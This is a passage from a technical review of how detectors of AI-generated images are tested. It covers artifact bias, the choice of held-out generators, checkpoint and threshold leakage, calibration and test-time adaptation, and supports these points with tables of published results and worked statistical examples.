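Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested the objection by changing the reconstruction method. They trained one detector on copies of photographs made with the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained another on copies made by degrading the same photographs and restoring them with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures. The first detector was better on diffusion images and the second on GAN images. A single detector trained on both kinds of copy did not reliably combine their strengths, so the researchers trained two separate detectors and a small network that merges their features. The combined system covers two kinds of trace, and a third kind of generator might need another detector.

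An experiment on partly edited photographs shows that detectors can learn to rely on narrow evidence. The decoder changes even the unedited parts of such pictures, so Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels everywhere outside the repainted area. They built 30,000 sets, each containing the photograph, the ordinary edit and the edit with its original background restored. All three images used the same JPEG settings, so a detector could not use format to tell them apart.

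| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary edits (%) | Accuracy, original background restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues' ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 55.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6 | 55.5 |

DDA caught 97.9% of the ordinary edits but only 19.5% of those with restored backgrounds. Most repainted areas were small, with a median of about 4% of the image, so little generated content remained to detect. The small area doesn't fully explain the drop, because the generated content was identical in both versions. Corvi and colleagues' detector also flagged 91% of real photographs that had only passed through the encoder and decoder. Replacing all the generated pixels with real ones changed the share of images it flagged by only about one percentage point.

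B-Free probably lost less because its training set included fakes with restored backgrounds. It still fell to 56% when the repainted area covered at most a fifth of the picture, which was true of 76% of the images.

For wholly generated images, a decoder's trace is legitimate evidence, because the decoder produced every pixel. But these aligned datasets also label a decoder's faithful copy of a photograph as fake, so the network learns to treat any picture from such a decoder as fake. A detector trained this way may flag a genuine photograph after a minor repair with an editing tool, and may accept a wholly generated image whose decoder works differently. Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge the second risk and expect B-Free to fail on future generators that make images in a completely different way.

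## Choosing the test images: designs that expose or hide the gap

The size of the generalisation gap a paper reports depends on which images the researchers kept out of training. Hulzebosch and colleagues demonstrated this with one CNN, Xception, which they trained on real and generated faces. The generators had learned from one of two photo collections, CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) or FFHQ (portraits of ordinary people from Flickr). The researchers then varied which aspects of the test images were new to the network.

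| What was new in the test | Training fakes | Test fakes | Fakes caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ | 99.9 |
| Truncation setting | StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ, more varied faces | 84.1 |
| Strong JPEG compression (quality 10) | StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ | 28.4 |
| Generator design | StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | 1.0 |
| Photographs the generator learned from | StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | 0.2 |
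| A better generator than the three in training | StarGAN, Glow and ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | 49.5 |
| A better generator and new photographs | StarGAN, Glow and ProGAN, CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN, FFHQ | 0.1 |

Images from the same generator design retrained on other photographs fooled the detector as thoroughly as images from a different design. A paper could report 84% on a "cross-model" test that changed only the generator's truncation setting.

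How generators rank in difficulty also depends on the detector. Cozzolino and colleagues' network ForensicTransfer, trained on StyleGAN's CelebA-HQ faces, detected 97.5% of StarGAN's fakes and 88.9% of ProGAN's, but only 0.3% of Glow's.

### Random splits within known sources

In the easiest design, researchers pool all their images and set some aside at random for testing. The test images are new but come from the same sources as the training images, so the score measures only whether a network can learn to recognise those sources. Hulzebosch and colleagues treat this score as an upper bound.

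A test can cover many modern generators without including any that are new to the detector. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 fakes from 26 generators, nearly half of them released in 2026, and matched them by topic with an equal number of photographs from LAION. They trained on 5% of the images and tested on the rest. They kept all fakes made from the same prompt on one side of the split so that near-copies of training images would not appear in the test set, but all 26 generators appear on both sides.

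The next table follows CNNSpot through their tests. DailyBench and Treasure-37 are other collections from 2026.

| Training of CNNSpot | Test set | Real images accepted (%) | Fakes caught (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | AIGI-26 | 96.2 | 9.4 | 52.8 |
| Retrained on AIGI-26 | AIGI-26 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| Retrained on AIGI-26 | DailyBench | 48.8 | 83.5 | 66.1 |
| Retrained on AIGI-26 | Treasure-37 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |

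The retrained network scored 84.8% on sources it had seen in training, but 17 to 19 points lower on the other two collections. Nearly all of that loss came from real photographs. The network still caught at least 80% of the fakes, but it called about half of the unfamiliar real images fake. Ding and colleagues' own detector fell similarly, from 88.5% to 69.8% and 68.3%.

Hu and colleagues' best detector averaged 95.58% after training on both generators of scientific figures. They describe this as better performance on seen generators.

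### One training source, many test sources

In the standard blind test, according to a review by Xu and colleagues, researchers train a detector on images from one generator and test it on images from several. Xu and colleagues argue that high accuracy after such narrow training suggests that the detector has found something common to all generators, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on future ones. This inference also depends on the test generators differing from the training generator and from each other, which they only partly do in the popular benchmarks.

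Wang and colleagues' collection, often called ForenSynths, established the design with ProGAN as the training source. *GenImage* extended it to diffusion models, with 1.35 million fakes and 1.33 million photographs. Each generator is paired with its own set of photographs, so no real image appears in two subsets.

Most later papers use only one row of *GenImage*'s matrix of training and test generators, the row for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *GenImage* recommended that row because it had the highest average over the eight test generators, in effect choosing the training source by its test score. Two of those eight generators are also close relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

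Newer benchmarks often reuse older test images. AIGCDetectBenchmark has 17 test subsets. According to *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, eight use fakes from Wang and colleagues' collection, seven come from *GenImage*, and only the DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL subsets come from neither. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) points out that AIGCDetectBenchmark and *GenImage* have the same Stable Diffusion tests, so a detector that does well on both has not passed two independent tests.

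A related problem with Ojha and colleagues' benchmark is that its average gives extra weight to two generators, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE. Eleven of its 19 subsets come from Wang and colleagues, and the other eight cover only four generators, because these two each appear three times with different settings. Together they account for six of the 19 scores in the average.

### Holding out a whole family

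A stricter design keeps an entire family of generators out of training. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) trains one detector on about 20,000 real and generated images, with ProGAN and StyleGAN as the only generators, and tests it on the diffusion models in *GenImage*. It trains another on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQDM and tests it on GANs. Both tests also include the collection that the training generators came from, so readers have to separate the results by family to see how well each detector handles the unseen one.

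*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning* shows what that separation reveals. It lists the accuracy of detectors trained on ProGAN for eight GAN subsets and nine diffusion subsets of AIGCDetectBenchmark. Averaging each group gives:

| Detector | GAN subsets (%) | Diffusion subsets (%) | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 97.8 | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| NPR | 90.5 | 77.4 | 83.6 |

Effort is nearly perfect on its own family and not far above guessing on the other. The published average describes neither case.

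Holding out a family of generators tests generalization only if that family leaves different traces from the generators used in training. Some autoregressive generators share a type of decoder with Latent Diffusion, so a test that trains on Latent Diffusion and holds out "autoregressive models" may be much easier than it appears.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

A detector can be trained only on images from existing generators, but once in use it will also face images from later ones. Training and testing on generators in order of release imitates this. According to *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), Epstein and colleagues at Adobe ran the first such test in 2023, with 14 generators, and found that performance dropped markedly whenever a generator with a substantially new design appeared.

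*AI-GenBench* turns the idea into a public benchmark. It covers 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, each with 5,000 images, and 180,000 photographs from ImageNet, COCO, LAION and RAISE. The procedure is:

1. Sort the generators by release date and divide them into nine groups of four.
2. Train the detector on the first group and test it on the second.
3. Add the second group to the training set, continue training and test on the third. Repeat until the last group.
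4. Report the results for the next group separately from those for the groups already seen.

The benchmark compresses, blurs, resizes and crops the test images to imitate online sharing. It also fixes how many altered copies of each training image a detector may learn from, so nobody can gain an advantage by generating more.

Pellegrini and colleagues tested three pretrained models. Averaged over all steps, the best accuracy on the next group was 85.3%, and a ResNet-50 pretrained as part of CLIP reached 73.4%. Accuracy varied between steps, and the largest drop came when detectors trained on 28 generators were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF. The training set already included Latent Diffusion, the direct ancestor of Stable Diffusion, so training on a generator's ancestor does not guarantee easy transfer. Shrinking the images to 224 pixels may have erased much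 of the decoder trace that Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion share.

*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adopts the same benchmark because ordinary unseen-generator tests don't account for time. This benchmark is retrospective, though, so researchers who design a detector in 2025 know how the generators of 2022 turned out and may choose a method that suits those generators. It also permits general-purpose pretrained models, whose training images may be newer than some of the "future" generators.

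The same trend appears in images from real posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) gathered 10,866 images that Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checks on X, had identified as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, and added an equal number of authentic images for each year. Published detectors caught a declining share of the fakes over the three years, while their false alarm rates stayed fairly stable. The newer fakes were therefore harder to catch, although some of the difference may come from changes in what people post and which posts attract a note.

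### Images found in the wild

In-the-wild sets come closest to an examiner's work, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Chameleon combines photographs from sites such as Unsplash with generated pictures from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, all found with the same search terms. It includes a generated picture only if two people independently judged it photorealistic. The set contains 14,863 real images and 11,170 fakes.

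The filter makes Chameleon a test of convincing fakes, so detectors probably miss more of its images than they would of generated images in general. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) describes some of the image sources as unknown. Civitai hosts many adaptations of Stable Diffusion, so a detector trained on Stable Diffusion may be tested on images from closely related models. CNNs mostly fail on this set, and the cause could be the generator, the processing or the subject of the image.

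The unequal numbers matter too. A program that calls every image real scores 57.1% on Chameleon, not 50%, unless the researchers report balanced accuracy.

Other sets trade these problems for different ones:

- WildRF takes its images from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter. Its Facebook part has only 160 fakes, so a measured miss rate of 50% could be off by about 8 points in either direction.
- AIGIBench includes two such sets. CommunityAI comes from art websites and SocialRF from social media, where its makers searched for fakes by AI-art hashtags and for real images by photography hashtags. Labels from hashtags are only as reliable as the people who typed them.
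- RRDataset (2025) contains images that its makers shared repeatedly through social media, or captured again after printing or displaying them. It tests whether evidence survives such handling.
- Deepfake-Eval-2024 collects fakes that circulated online in 2024. It is a snapshot of one year, and its age now limits what it can show about current generators.

OpenFake has many named generators, which makes it useful for training as well as testing. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detector on 50,000 OpenFake images made by 35 methods and another of the same kind on 288,000 AIGIBench images made by two methods. It then tested both detectors on a new set of images from 28 recent generators and photographs from current smartphones and photo websites.

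| Test generator | Trained on AIGIBench (%) | Trained on OpenFake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.2 | 70.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 90.9 | 74.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Kolors | 76.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

Each detector does best on fakes from the same period as its training fakes. The same test set can therefore be blind for one detector but not for another, and comparing them partly measures how much their training sets overlap with the test set.

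### "Unseen" generators that are close relatives

A generator held out for testing may be almost the same as one used in training. *GenImage* counts Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 as separate sources, but both began from the same saved copy of version 1.2, and their training settings differed only in length, with 225,000 steps for 1.4 and 595,000 for 1.5. It is therefore no surprise that detectors transfer almost perfectly between them.

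Some tests on newer models also count generators from the same family as unseen. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* trained a detector on images from FLUX-dev and tested it on eight generators as unseen, three of which were FLUX-Krea, FLUX-Kontext and FLUX-Pro. Their scores are useful for someone who expects more FLUX images, but they are weak evidence of transfer to a generator with a new design.

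### Choices made on the test set

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages. If researchers choose the checkpoint that scores best on images from the test generators, the test is no longer blind, even though they never used those images to update the network's weights.

Suppose ten checkpoints each have a long-run accuracy of 68%, but their scores on one test set vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so researchers who reported the highest score would report about 71%. The three extra points are due to chance and would, on average, disappear on a new test set.

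In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) disclose this practice, which few papers do. They train detectors on small patches of an image and report 71.29% accuracy on Chameleon for an Xception network, using the checkpoint that scored best on Chameleon itself. The run's separately saved best checkpoint reached 68.03%. Their main result on *GenImage*, 95.40% for a ResNet-50, likewise uses the checkpoint with the highest average over the eight test generators. They could not reconstruct how they had chosen most of their other checkpoints, and they warn readers against treating the comparisons as unbiased.

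Settings can leak in the same way. The detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning* sorts images into 16 groups by content and limits one internal adjustment to 30 degrees. The paper lists its accuracy on Chameleon for other values:

| Number of groups | Accuracy (%) | Limit on adjustment | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.82 | 10° | 93.65 |
| 16 (published) | 96.07 | 20° | 88.00 |
| 32 | 90.69 | 30° (published) | 96.07 |
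| 64 | 73.87 | 45° | 85.28 |

The published version has the best value in both columns, and Chameleon is also one of the paper's main tests. The 96.07% is probably optimistic, because a user with a new collection would not know which value to pick. AP hardly changed across these settings and never fell below 98.9, so the settings mostly affect where the cut-off falls.

Researchers who know that a benchmark compresses and blurs its test images can also train on the same kinds of damage. Their detector may then look robust to online sharing in general when it handles only the processing it was trained on.

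Giakoumoglou and colleagues handled the problem more openly. They reported using Chameleon as the validation set for choosing the checkpoints of all five detectors. They also scored the generators released after Chameleon separately, in case Chameleon and the test set shared some older ones. Only the scores on the later generators therefore count as evidence of blind detection.

### The same photographs on both sides

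Many tests take all their photographs from one collection. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning*, the main experiment divides the 2,650 photographs of Flickr2K into 2,000 for training, 350 for validation and 300 for testing. Even if a detector flagged none of the 300, its actual false alarm rate on Flickr2K could still be about 1%, and the test would not measure how often it flags photographs from phones or newspapers.

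Drawing the real images from a shared collection can also inflate a detector's average accuracy. Real images usually make up half of a test, so a detector that has learned the look of that collection can reach nearly 50% accuracy from them alone. It can lose this advantage on other photographs, as CNNSpot did when its accuracy collapsed on those in DailyBench and Treasure-37.

### Three summaries of one matrix

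Even in a clean test, the average accuracy can be misleading. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy, in percent, for three rows of the *GenImage* matrix.

| Trained on | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | Wukong | Midjourney | ADM | GLIDE | VQDM | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| Midjourney | 76.4 | 76.9 | 71.4 | 98.8 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
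| ADM | 53.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 61.5 | 88.3 |

For the first row, the average over all eight sources is 576.7 / 8 = 72.1. It falls to 476.8 / 7 = 68.1 without the training source, and to 278.9 / 5 = 55.8 without the two sources related to it as well. The worst unseen source is BigGAN, at 52.0.

| Trained on | Full average | Unseen sources only | Known relatives also removed | Worst unseen source |
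|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.0 (BigGAN) |
| Midjourney | 71.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 50.1 (BigGAN) |
| ADM | 70.5 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 53.0 (Wukong) |

ADM's known relative is GLIDE, whose network follows ADM's design. Midjourney does not publish its design, so outsiders cannot say which generators are related to it.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the best training source by the first two averages and the worst by the third. Its full average looks respectable because three of the eight test sources belong to its own family. A detector that is perfect on k of n test sources and guesses on the rest averages 50 + 50k/n percent, which is 68.75% for three of eight. The ResNet-50's 72.1% is only about three points higher.

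Removing relatives leaves each row with a different set of test generators, and only VQDM and BigGAN remain in all three. On those two, training on ADM averages 74.9%, training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 54.3%, and training on Midjourney averages 51.3%, which is yet another ranking. No single average of this matrix can therefore show which training source is best.

The worst column is the easiest to act on because each of the three detectors is close to guessing on at least one generator, and an examiner who doesn't know an image's source cannot rule out that generator. Adding generators to the test can lower a detector's worst score but never raise it, so comparing worst scores is fair only when the detectors were tested on the same generators.

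*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning* reports a worst case of 85.33% over ten unseen "generators", compared with 70.33% for the best earlier method. The ten apparently comprise seven generators and the three websites of WildRF, so "generators" is a loose label, but the worst case is more informative to a prospective user than an average would be.

### A specification for a blind test

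A test that avoids these problems would meet the following conditions, most of which a reader can check in a paper's description of its data.

1. The researchers list every training and test source with its release date, its parent model and its decoder, as far as anyone knows them. Sources that share a parent or a decoder count as one family.
2. At least one whole family in the test is absent from training, and at least one test source appeared after the researchers had finished the detector.
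3. The researchers choose the checkpoint, the settings, the image processing and the threshold on separate validation data. If they have five generators, for example, they can train on three, make every choice on the fourth and touch the fifth only once.
4. The test photographs include a collection that supplied no training images, and the paper gives the false alarm rate for each collection.
5. Real and fake files match in format, size and subject, so that the network cannot score by telling files apart.
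6. Each test source has enough images. With 1,000 fakes, sampling error alone can shift a miss rate by up to about 3 points either way.
7. The paper prints one result per source and summarises seen sources, unseen relatives and unseen families separately, along with the worst unseen source.
8. In-the-wild results stand apart from the rest, with the numbers of real and fake images and an account of how the makers assigned the labels.

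When a paper breaks condition 7 but prints the full table, a reader can remove the seen source and its relatives and quickly compute a fairer average. But when researchers break condition 3 by picking their checkpoint on the test generators, they rarely report the discarded checkpoints, and only a test on fresh sources can show how much of the score was luck.

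## Scoring the test: thresholds, ranking measures and false alarms

A detector gives each image a score, and a threshold on that score decides whether the image is labelled real or fake. When images come from an unseen source, the scores can stop separating real from fake, or they can still separate them but at a different threshold. Accuracy can be equally poor in both cases, but they need different fixes.

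### Threshold shift and lost ranking

Suppose a detector computes a number z for each image and converts it into a score, with a z of 0 giving a score of 0.5. For each kind of image, z follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is −4 for photographs, +4 for fakes from the training source and −1 for fakes from an unseen generator. A threshold of 0 separates the photographs from the training-source fakes almost perfectly.

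At a threshold of 0, the detector catches only the 16% of unseen fakes that score more than one standard deviation above the centre of their scores. It correctly labels nearly all the photographs as real, so its accuracy is 58%. But an unseen fake scores higher than a photograph in 98% of pairs, and a threshold of −2.5, halfway between the two centres, would raise accuracy to 93%.

Another generator could produce the same 58% for a different reason. Suppose 16% of its images contain a trace the detector has learned to recognise, and their scores centre on +4. The detector cannot distinguish the other 84% from photographs, and their scores centre on −4.

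| | Threshold shift | Lost ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Where the unseen fakes lie | All around −1 | 16% around +4, 84% around −4 |
| Unseen fakes caught at threshold 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Accuracy at threshold 0 | 58% | 58% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 93% | 58% |

Moving the threshold corrects a shift in a detector's scores, but a detector that no longer ranks fake images above real ones needs better features or new training data. Either failure can occur when "real" becomes a "sink class", meaning that the network treats any image without a familiar fake pattern as real.

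A high AUC on each test set separately doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for all of them. Suppose a second test set has photographs with scores centred on −1, perhaps because a website compressed them, and fakes with scores centred on +2. Its AUC is also 0.98, but its photographs score the same as the fakes in the first set, so the best single threshold for both sets together is right only 75% of the time.

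### A formula for the displaced threshold

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, treat the failure on unseen fakes as mainly a threshold shift. Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem. An ideal detector trained with the cross-entropy loss computes, for an image x,

z(x) = log [ p_old(x | fake) / p(x | real) ] + log [ odds of a fake in training ]

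Here p_old(x | fake) is the probability of x among the training fakes, p(x | real) is its probability among photographs, and the odds are the share of fakes divided by the share of real images. A positive z means the image is more likely fake than real.

When the fakes change and the photographs do not, the ideal value becomes z(x) + Δ(x), where

Δ(x) = log [ p_new(x | fake) / p_old(x | fake) ] + log [ new odds / training odds ]

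The detector should therefore call an image fake when z(x) is greater than −Δ(x), not when it is greater than 0.

The second term of Δ depends only on how common fakes are. If half the training images were fake but only 1% of the images in use are, the odds that an image is fake fall from 1 to 1/99 and the term is −4.6. The threshold should then rise to a z of 4.6, or a score of 0.99. In the paper's two main benchmarks, half the images are fake and this term is zero.

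The first term can differ from image to image. Yang and colleagues assume that it is roughly the same number c for all the new fakes, which makes Δ a constant. One correction to the threshold then serves every image. They estimate it in two ways, by default from 100 images drawn from the test set:

- With labels, they smooth the z values of the real and fake images into two curves and choose the threshold with the lowest total of false alarm rate and miss rate.
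- Without labels, they set the threshold at the mean of all the z values.

### What the correction gained

The researchers applied the correction to nine existing detectors without retraining them. Besides CNNSpot, these are FreDect (Frank and colleagues' frequency method), Fusing (which combines the whole image with patches), LNP (which uses noise patterns), LGrad (which uses the gradients of a pretrained CNN), AIDE (which combines low-level traces with features that describe the content), and three detectors built on CLIP, namely UnivFD, RINE and Effort. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the correction that uses labels. The detectors in the AIGCDetectBenchmark columns were trained on ProGAN, and those in the other columns on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

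| Detector | AIGCDetectBenchmark, before | After | GenImage, before | After | Chameleon, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 70.8 | 78.2 | 69.4 | 74.4 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| FreDect | 64.0 | 68.9 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| Fusing | 68.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| LNP | 81.1 | 88.4 | 74.8 | 87.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| LGrad | 77.5 | 79.6 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| UnivFD | 78.4 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
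| RINE | 86.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 97.9 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| AIDE | 92.8 | 94.4 | 88.2 | 93.3 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| Effort | 79.4 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 96.6 | 63.2 | 67.4 |

Every average rose, but on Chameleon four of the nine detectors ended less than three points above 57.1%, the accuracy of calling every image real. RINE gained 16 points on GenImage but almost nothing on Chameleon, where the scores of real and fake images overlap heavily for all nine detectors.

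The two failures are easier to tell apart in the results for individual generators. This table compares RINE with CNNSpot on the five *GenImage* generators not closely related to the training source.

| Test generator | RINE, before | RINE, after | CNNSpot, before | CNNSpot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 69.4 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 76.1 |
| GLIDE | 53.2 | 97.3 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| ADM | 56.7 | 92.9 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
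| VQDM | 89.0 | 98.7 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| BigGAN | 86.2 | 98.5 | 50.0 | 49.1 |

Both detectors started close to chance on GLIDE. RINE still ranked fake images above real ones almost as well as before, but its threshold was in the wrong place. CNNSpot largely lost this ability to rank on GLIDE and, as far as these figures show, lost it entirely on BigGAN.

The correction without labels worked nearly as well for RINE, at 97.6% on *GenImage*, but it lowered CNNSpot's accuracy on BigGAN from 50.0% to 38.1%. At that accuracy, CNNSpot flagged a larger share of the photographs than of the fakes, so its ranking there was partly reversed.

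### Testing the constant-ratio assumption

Taken strictly, the assumption covers only new fakes that are a subset of the old ones, in the same relative proportions as before. If p_new is e^c times p_old wherever new fakes occur, the old distribution must give that region a probability of e^−c, because the probabilities of all the new fakes add up to 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so c cannot be negative.

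For example, a new generator might produce only images like the hardest tenth of the training fakes. Then c = log 10 = 2.3, and the threshold should drop to a z of −2.3, or a score of 0.09. These images have familiar traces in a new mixture. A fake with a new trace would have almost no probability under the old distribution, so its ratio would be enormous and could be quite different from the next fake's.

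The method can still work when the ratio of new to old fakes is not constant across scores. In the bell-curve example, the log of that ratio at a given z is 7.5 − 5z, which is 7.5 at the old threshold and 20 at the best one. A single threshold is still ideal because the ratio of new fakes to photographs rises steadily with z. The correction only requires that a higher z still means a higher chance of being fake. RINE's gains are good evidence that its ranking still holds, but not that the ratio of new to old fakes is constant.

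The version without labels also depends on a half-fake test set. In the same example, with equal numbers of photographs and unseen fakes, the mean z is −2.5, which is the best threshold. If only 10% of the images are fake, the mean falls to −3.7, and using it as the threshold flags 38% of the photographs. At 1% fake, it flags 49%. In an ordinary stream of uploads, where few images are fake, most of the flagged images would therefore be real photographs.

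CNNSpot's false alarms on the unfamiliar photographs in DailyBench and Treasure-37 show that Yang and colleagues' assumption that the photographs stay the same can also fail.

### Who picks the threshold, and on which images

Many papers keep the default threshold of 0.5. *REALIS* used it to test a range of published detectors, which caught an average of 69.3% of the fakes among its ordinary test images and 44.7% in a set named Expert. The average false alarm rate stayed at 16%, but it was under 1% for three detectors and between 52% and 59% for Effort. LASTED, one of the detectors with few false alarms, had an AUC of 0.81 on the Expert set but caught only 12% of the fakes, because nearly all real and fake images scored below 0.5.

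Other researchers choose the threshold on validation images and then keep it fixed. Thakur and colleagues, testing on paintings, tried 99 values between 0.01 and 0.99, kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on validation data, and didn't adjust it for the unseen generator. Kuturin and colleagues did the same with their shopping photographs and reported no results from a threshold tuned on test labels.

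Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generated Images Are Easier to Forget*, tested how much the choice of validation fakes matters. Their detector compares a pretrained model's features for an image before and after 90% of the weights in one layer are deleted, because the features of generated images tend to change more. They set the threshold on 1,000 ProGAN images and 1,000 photographs. When they set it on each *GenImage* generator instead, the threshold ranged from 0.912 to 0.947, and accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 79.4% to 82.0%. The researchers call this variability substantial, but it is small beside RINE's gain of 44 points on GLIDE. One likely reason is that this version of their detector never trained on fakes, so there was no training generator for other generators' scores to shift away from.

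Some papers choose the best threshold separately for each test set. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say they do this for accuracy, following Ojha and colleagues, and they treat AUC and AP as their main measures. But their *GenImage* table lists these accuracies beside figures copied from an earlier paper, and it does not show whether the copied figures also used thresholds chosen for each test set.

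A threshold tuned on the test images is not blind, because it depends on labelled fakes from the unseen source. The resulting accuracy reflects how well the detector ranks fake images above real ones, and is an upper limit on what a user with one fixed threshold would get. Tuning also inflates accuracy by fitting chance differences in the scores. On 100 real and 100 fake images, a detector that assigned scores at random would average about 54% at its best threshold.

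The same problem arises when researchers compress or blur the test images. In *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Khan and Jion (2025) chose thresholds on undamaged images and kept them for every kind of damage. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the accuracy of a CNN with high-pass filtering fell from 93.3% to 61.5%, while that of a vision transformer fell from 92.9% to 88.4%.

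All seven generators were in the training set, so this was not a blind test. The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same images they used to compute the scores for undamaged images. Their AUC for the CNN is 0.98 in one run but averages 0.76 over three others, and these figures are hard to reconcile. The protocol is sound, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the effect of their correction on compressed images as a gain in robustness. At JPEG quality 90, it raised CNNSpot from 63.2% to 77.4%. A website that receives files with many unknown histories could not choose a separate threshold for each history.

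### Setting the threshold from photographs alone

A user can set a threshold with photographs alone, which are easier to collect than fakes from an unseen generator. In *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the researchers score 5,000 photographs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the 4,751st as the threshold for every test generator. This leaves 249 photographs, just under 5%, above the threshold.

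In the bell-curve example, this method recovers most of what a threshold tuned on the unseen fakes would catch, without using any of them:

| Allowed false alarm rate | Threshold on z | Unseen fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.36 | 91% |
| 1% | −1.67 | 75% |
| 0.1% | −0.91 | 46% |

An AUC of 0.98 is thus compatible with missing more than half the fakes when false alarms have to be very rare.

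A threshold set on real photographs keeps false alarms at the allowed rate only if future photographs resemble those used to set it. Xu and colleagues compared a threshold chosen on labelled images with thresholds set from three collections of photographs. With one pretrained model, using a collection that included social media photographs instead of the labelled images raised the share of fakes caught over 24 test sets from 88.9% to 91.3%. It also raised the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 4.1%, and from 2.5% to 7.6% on images found in the wild. With another model, the thresholds set from photographs were higher than the one chosen on labelled images, so the share of fakes caught and the false alarm rate both fell.

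The choice of threshold changed balanced accuracy by at most 1.7 points in these comparisons, but it made a large difference on a collection called MLLMGenSet. The labelled threshold caught 17.8% of the fakes there, while the photograph-only thresholds caught between 25.6% and 39.0%, with false alarm rates of 0.8% to 1.9%. Most of the fakes were still missed, so changing the threshold solved only part of the problem.

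### Adapting the detector to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation goes further than moving a threshold. The detector keeps adjusting some of its weights in use, on the images it has to judge and without labels. A common method reduces the entropy of the detector's scores:

entropy = −s · log s − (1 − s) · log(1 − s)

Entropy is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so this training pushes every score towards the nearer end. A fake that scores 0.6 moves towards 1, but a missed fake that scores 0.2 moves towards 0, so the wrong prediction becomes more confident.

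*DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal to counter this. Its detector has two branches, a frozen CLIP model and a small CNN that looks for local traces, and a gate that sets how much weight each branch gets. For every batch of 64 unlabelled images, it takes ten small training steps to reduce both the entropy and the disagreement between the branches. Further penalties keep the detector close to its original state. Only the gate, a few scaling weights and the constant added to each branch's output can change. Changing such a constant is much the same as moving a threshold, but changing the gate or the scaling weights can also change the ranking.

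The researchers trained on seven of the eight *GenImage* generators and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each generator. Adaptation raised the average accuracy from 89.4% to 92.0%. On ADM, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.2% and AP from 86.5 to 90.5, so the ranking improved along with the threshold. Reducing the entropy alone gave only 76.1%. Three other adaptation methods, applied to the same detector, lowered its average accuracy to 87.9%, 84.5% and 81.3%.

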